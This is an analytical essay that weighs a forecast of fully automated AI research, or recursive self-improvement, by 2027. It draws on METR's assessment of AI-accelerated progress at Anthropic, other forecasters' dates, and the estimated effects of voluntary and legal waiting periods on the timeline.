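Clark made his forecast about 14 and a half months before the end of 2027. If progress doubled its old pace, that period would bring as much progress as 29 months at the old pace, which would have taken until about March 2029. At 1.3 times the old pace, the equivalent date is May 2028, and at three times it is around the end of May 2030. Someone who had expected full RSI in early 2029 and had assumed no speed-up would therefore have good reason to move their forecast to late 2027. Most forecasters had already assumed some speed-up, so their dates should move less.

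METR's findings on autonomy are less favourable to Clark. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could do so soon. The doubling also concerns tasks that software or another model can grade. AI does best on these tasks, but most of the work that still needs people cannot be graded this way.

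### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of progress implies a much larger boost to the people doing the research, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Models improve because companies train them on more chips and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and chips still contribute one, better methods must contribute three, so researchers must be improving methods three times as fast as before. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

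Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments hasn't sped up, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to methods, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the boost to labour has to grow over time to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the required boost is about tenfold today, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

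Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak evidence. Anthropic itself thought its staff's fourfold estimate in March was too high. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its size and wording, and because people are bad at judging such things. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* exactly what Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent answering. It added that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten its timelines.

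If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, the gain is now far larger than the one Redwood Research doubted in the spring. If the staff are still overestimating, then either the doubling is partly an artefact or labour matters more than the calculation assumes. The public evidence is not enough to tell which. Cotra nonetheless considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and notes that a naive extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, gives superintelligence within a year.

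### A threshold that Anthropic met in advance

On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are two ways to meet it.

One is to have a model that could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, which is very close to Clark's "full RSI". Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document released with the model), dated 9 November, that the model did not seem close to this.

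The other way to meet the threshold is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline pace. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" all this. It declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. It did not specify which future models it meant, how large a speed-up it expected or when.

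Acting on an expectation makes sense as a safety measure, because by the time faster progress appears in test scores, the research behind it is already months old. In an earlier version of the filing, dated 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Some outsiders think Anthropic was late. Cotra thinks it had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the company had done so by 15 July. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that it was 1.97, but METR's uncertainty is too wide to distinguish that from 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company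 had not crossed the threshold by then.

The statement of 10 November adds little independent support for Clark's date, because it is also a forecast by people at his company. The assessment of Mythos 5.2 is more informative. It implies that, for Clark's forecast to come true, Anthropic or a competitor must go in less than 14 months from a model that is not close to replacing its researchers to one that can replace them.

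### Forecasts of different events

Few people have forecast exactly the same thing as Clark. The closest match is the AI Futures Project's forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which the group moved to 2027 after METR's assessment.

The writer Benjamin Todd also reached a date close to Clark's. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz's own "naive extrapolation" from METR's figures puts full RSI less than a year away.

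In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might fail. The first goal looks met if an intern is someone who can make progress on a problem that a supervisor has set. GPT-6 Astra probably beat the best experts at designing experiments on TasteVal, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September under the direction of its mathematicians. The second goal is much nearer to full RSI, and its target date is a few months after the end of 2027, the year Clark now forecasts.

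Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts something broader, "Minimal AGI", meaning an AI system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Legg now puts the chance of this before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Such a system need not be able to do AI research, because most people can't. An AI system might also automate AI research while still failing at things most people find easy, such as seeing whether a bookcase has room for more books. Legg's 65% therefore doesn't estimate the chance of Clark's event, though both forecasts are signs that leaders in the field think large changes are near.

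| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Clark | 12 October 2026 | Full RSI becomes possible | 2027 likelier than 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | After METR's assessment | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Cotra | 6 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the speed-up compounds |
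| Mowshowitz | 9 November 2026 | Full RSI | Possibly within a year |
| Todd | November 2026 | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Legg | 25 November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

The two entries that say "within a year" are extrapolations, and neither comes with a probability.

The best-known sceptical arguments concern stages later than the one Clark forecasts. Tadepalli doubts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, and Nesov doubts that automated research would lead to runaway progress, but both could be right even if Clark is too. A sceptic of Clark's forecast would have to argue that the last human contributions, such as choosing problems and judging which small results to trust at full scale, will take AI years longer to master than the rest of the work. The evidence from TASTE and from METR's work on autonomy is far from ruling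 out that view.

#### Who moved, and on what evidence

Nearly everyone who changed their forecast in 2026 moved to an earlier date. TasteVal influenced both Clark and the AI Futures Project, and METR's assessment then led the group to bring its date forward. In the spring, Todd still treated the question as open in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Among other trends, he examined the revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Much of the faster growth came about because Anthropic, which had always grown faster, made up a larger share of the total.

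According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Their finding of a large speedup is somewhat more credible because they had expected little and have no shares in Anthropic.

The agreement among forecasts around the end of 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI Futures Project, Cotra, Mowshowitz and Todd all drew on figures from Anthropic. The first three used the same assessment. If the index understated Anthropic's progress before October 2025, all of these forecasts are too early for the same reason. Clark's forecast came before the assessment and rests on other evidence, so it is at least partly independent of them.

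### The weight of an insider's forecast

The reasons Clark gave in October are public. P-Zero Research, not Anthropic, made TasteVal, and anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample by hand. But Clark works at Anthropic, which has forecasts of its future models' performance that METR saw but could not describe. Someone who knows those forecasts can't easily set them aside when deciding which public results are significant. Clark's date may therefore reflect more information than his argument does, and a reader who tests only the argument could underrate the date.

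It is hard to say how much more. METR saw a great deal of private evidence and still could not rule out either 1.3 or 3. People with inside knowledge also disagree with each other, which suggests that such knowledge doesn't settle the matter.

Clark has a clear commercial interest in the forecast because he owns a large stake in Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, two weeks after his newsletter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement (RSI), the core of the business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Predicting full RSI in 2027 is close to predicting that the plan will soon work.

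Critics accuse AI companies of marketing, meaning that they exaggerate what their models will soon do to impress investors and customers. Critics also accuse them of regulatory capture, meaning that they exaggerate the danger to get rules that large companies can live with and small ones can't. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of both marketing and regulatory capture.

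Calling for a slowdown evidently doesn't have to cost a company anything, so the usual reply that no company would talk down its own product this way is not very convincing. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, on 30 November, when Amodei announced limits on the company's own work, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, though, so the announcement may not have caused the rise.

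A better reply is that people with less to gain have reached similar conclusions. METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, and the AI Futures Project sells no models. In July, 1,386 employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Many of the signatories presumably own shares too, so their statement is weaker evidence than METR's conclusions. Anthropic also admitted just before a share sale that its newest model isn't close to replacing its researchers, which would be odd if it were trying to exaggerate.

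Clark wrote in October that he was trying to be truthful and to be clear about his "own culpability". There is no good reason to doubt this, but he could still be biased. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and they then work alongside others who expect the same.

#### How insiders have done so far

Past accuracy is a better guide than motive to how reliable a forecaster is. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the most accurate and slightly overestimated it.

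Some forecasts for 2026 were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

This is a good reason not to dismiss Clark as a salesman, but it isn't enough reason to adopt his date. All the forecasts come from a single period in which progress sped up, when the most optimistic group will usually look right. They also concern things like revenue and benchmark scores, which rise gradually, so a small misjudgment leads to only a small error. Full RSI requires AI to master the last and hardest parts of the work, for which there is no trend of scores to extend. Even slight optimism would matter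 here, because Clark claims only that 2027 is more likely than 2028.

### Delays that companies choose

On 30 November Amodei, Clark's chief executive, defined "full RSI", which Clark had not done. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei wrote that, at one extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, "all without any human intervention and understanding". He thinks that AI can't do this yet but may be able to "in the near future", and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it.

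Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also said it will not use any model that advances the frontier in research aimed at making future models more capable for the first 14 days after training that model. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

The AI Futures Project ran these measures through its model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence would arrive. All the figures are medians or single estimates from very uncertain simulations.

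| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Training run put off by six weeks | No separate figure; 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work; 126 days for superintelligence with a 60-day wait |

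A six-week delay sets Anthropic back by only two or three days, because its staff and existing AI models keep finding better methods that the postponed run can use. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback. A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new AI model. Even then, researchers can keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

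Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly small and compares it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Fourteen days is indeed slight as a safety measure, and it is too short to affect Clark's forecast much.

A longer wait could affect it. In the earlier illustration, full RSI has a 35% chance of becoming possible in 2027 and a 25% chance in 2028, spread evenly within each year. A two-month delay, about what the AI Futures Project expects from a 60- to 90-day rule, would lower the 2027 figure to about 29% and raise the 2028 figure to about 27%. The lead of 2027 over 2028 that Clark reported in October would almost disappear, even though what is technically possible had not changed.

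Waiting periods delay the ability itself by slowing the research that leads to it. A decision never to let a model build its successor unsupervised would delay only the use of that ability. Either kind of restraint has to cover more than one company to determine when full RSI first becomes possible anywhere. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's October filing left most of the pacing for the industry to agree on, and the 14-day wait, which the company calls an experiment, doesn't bind its competitors.
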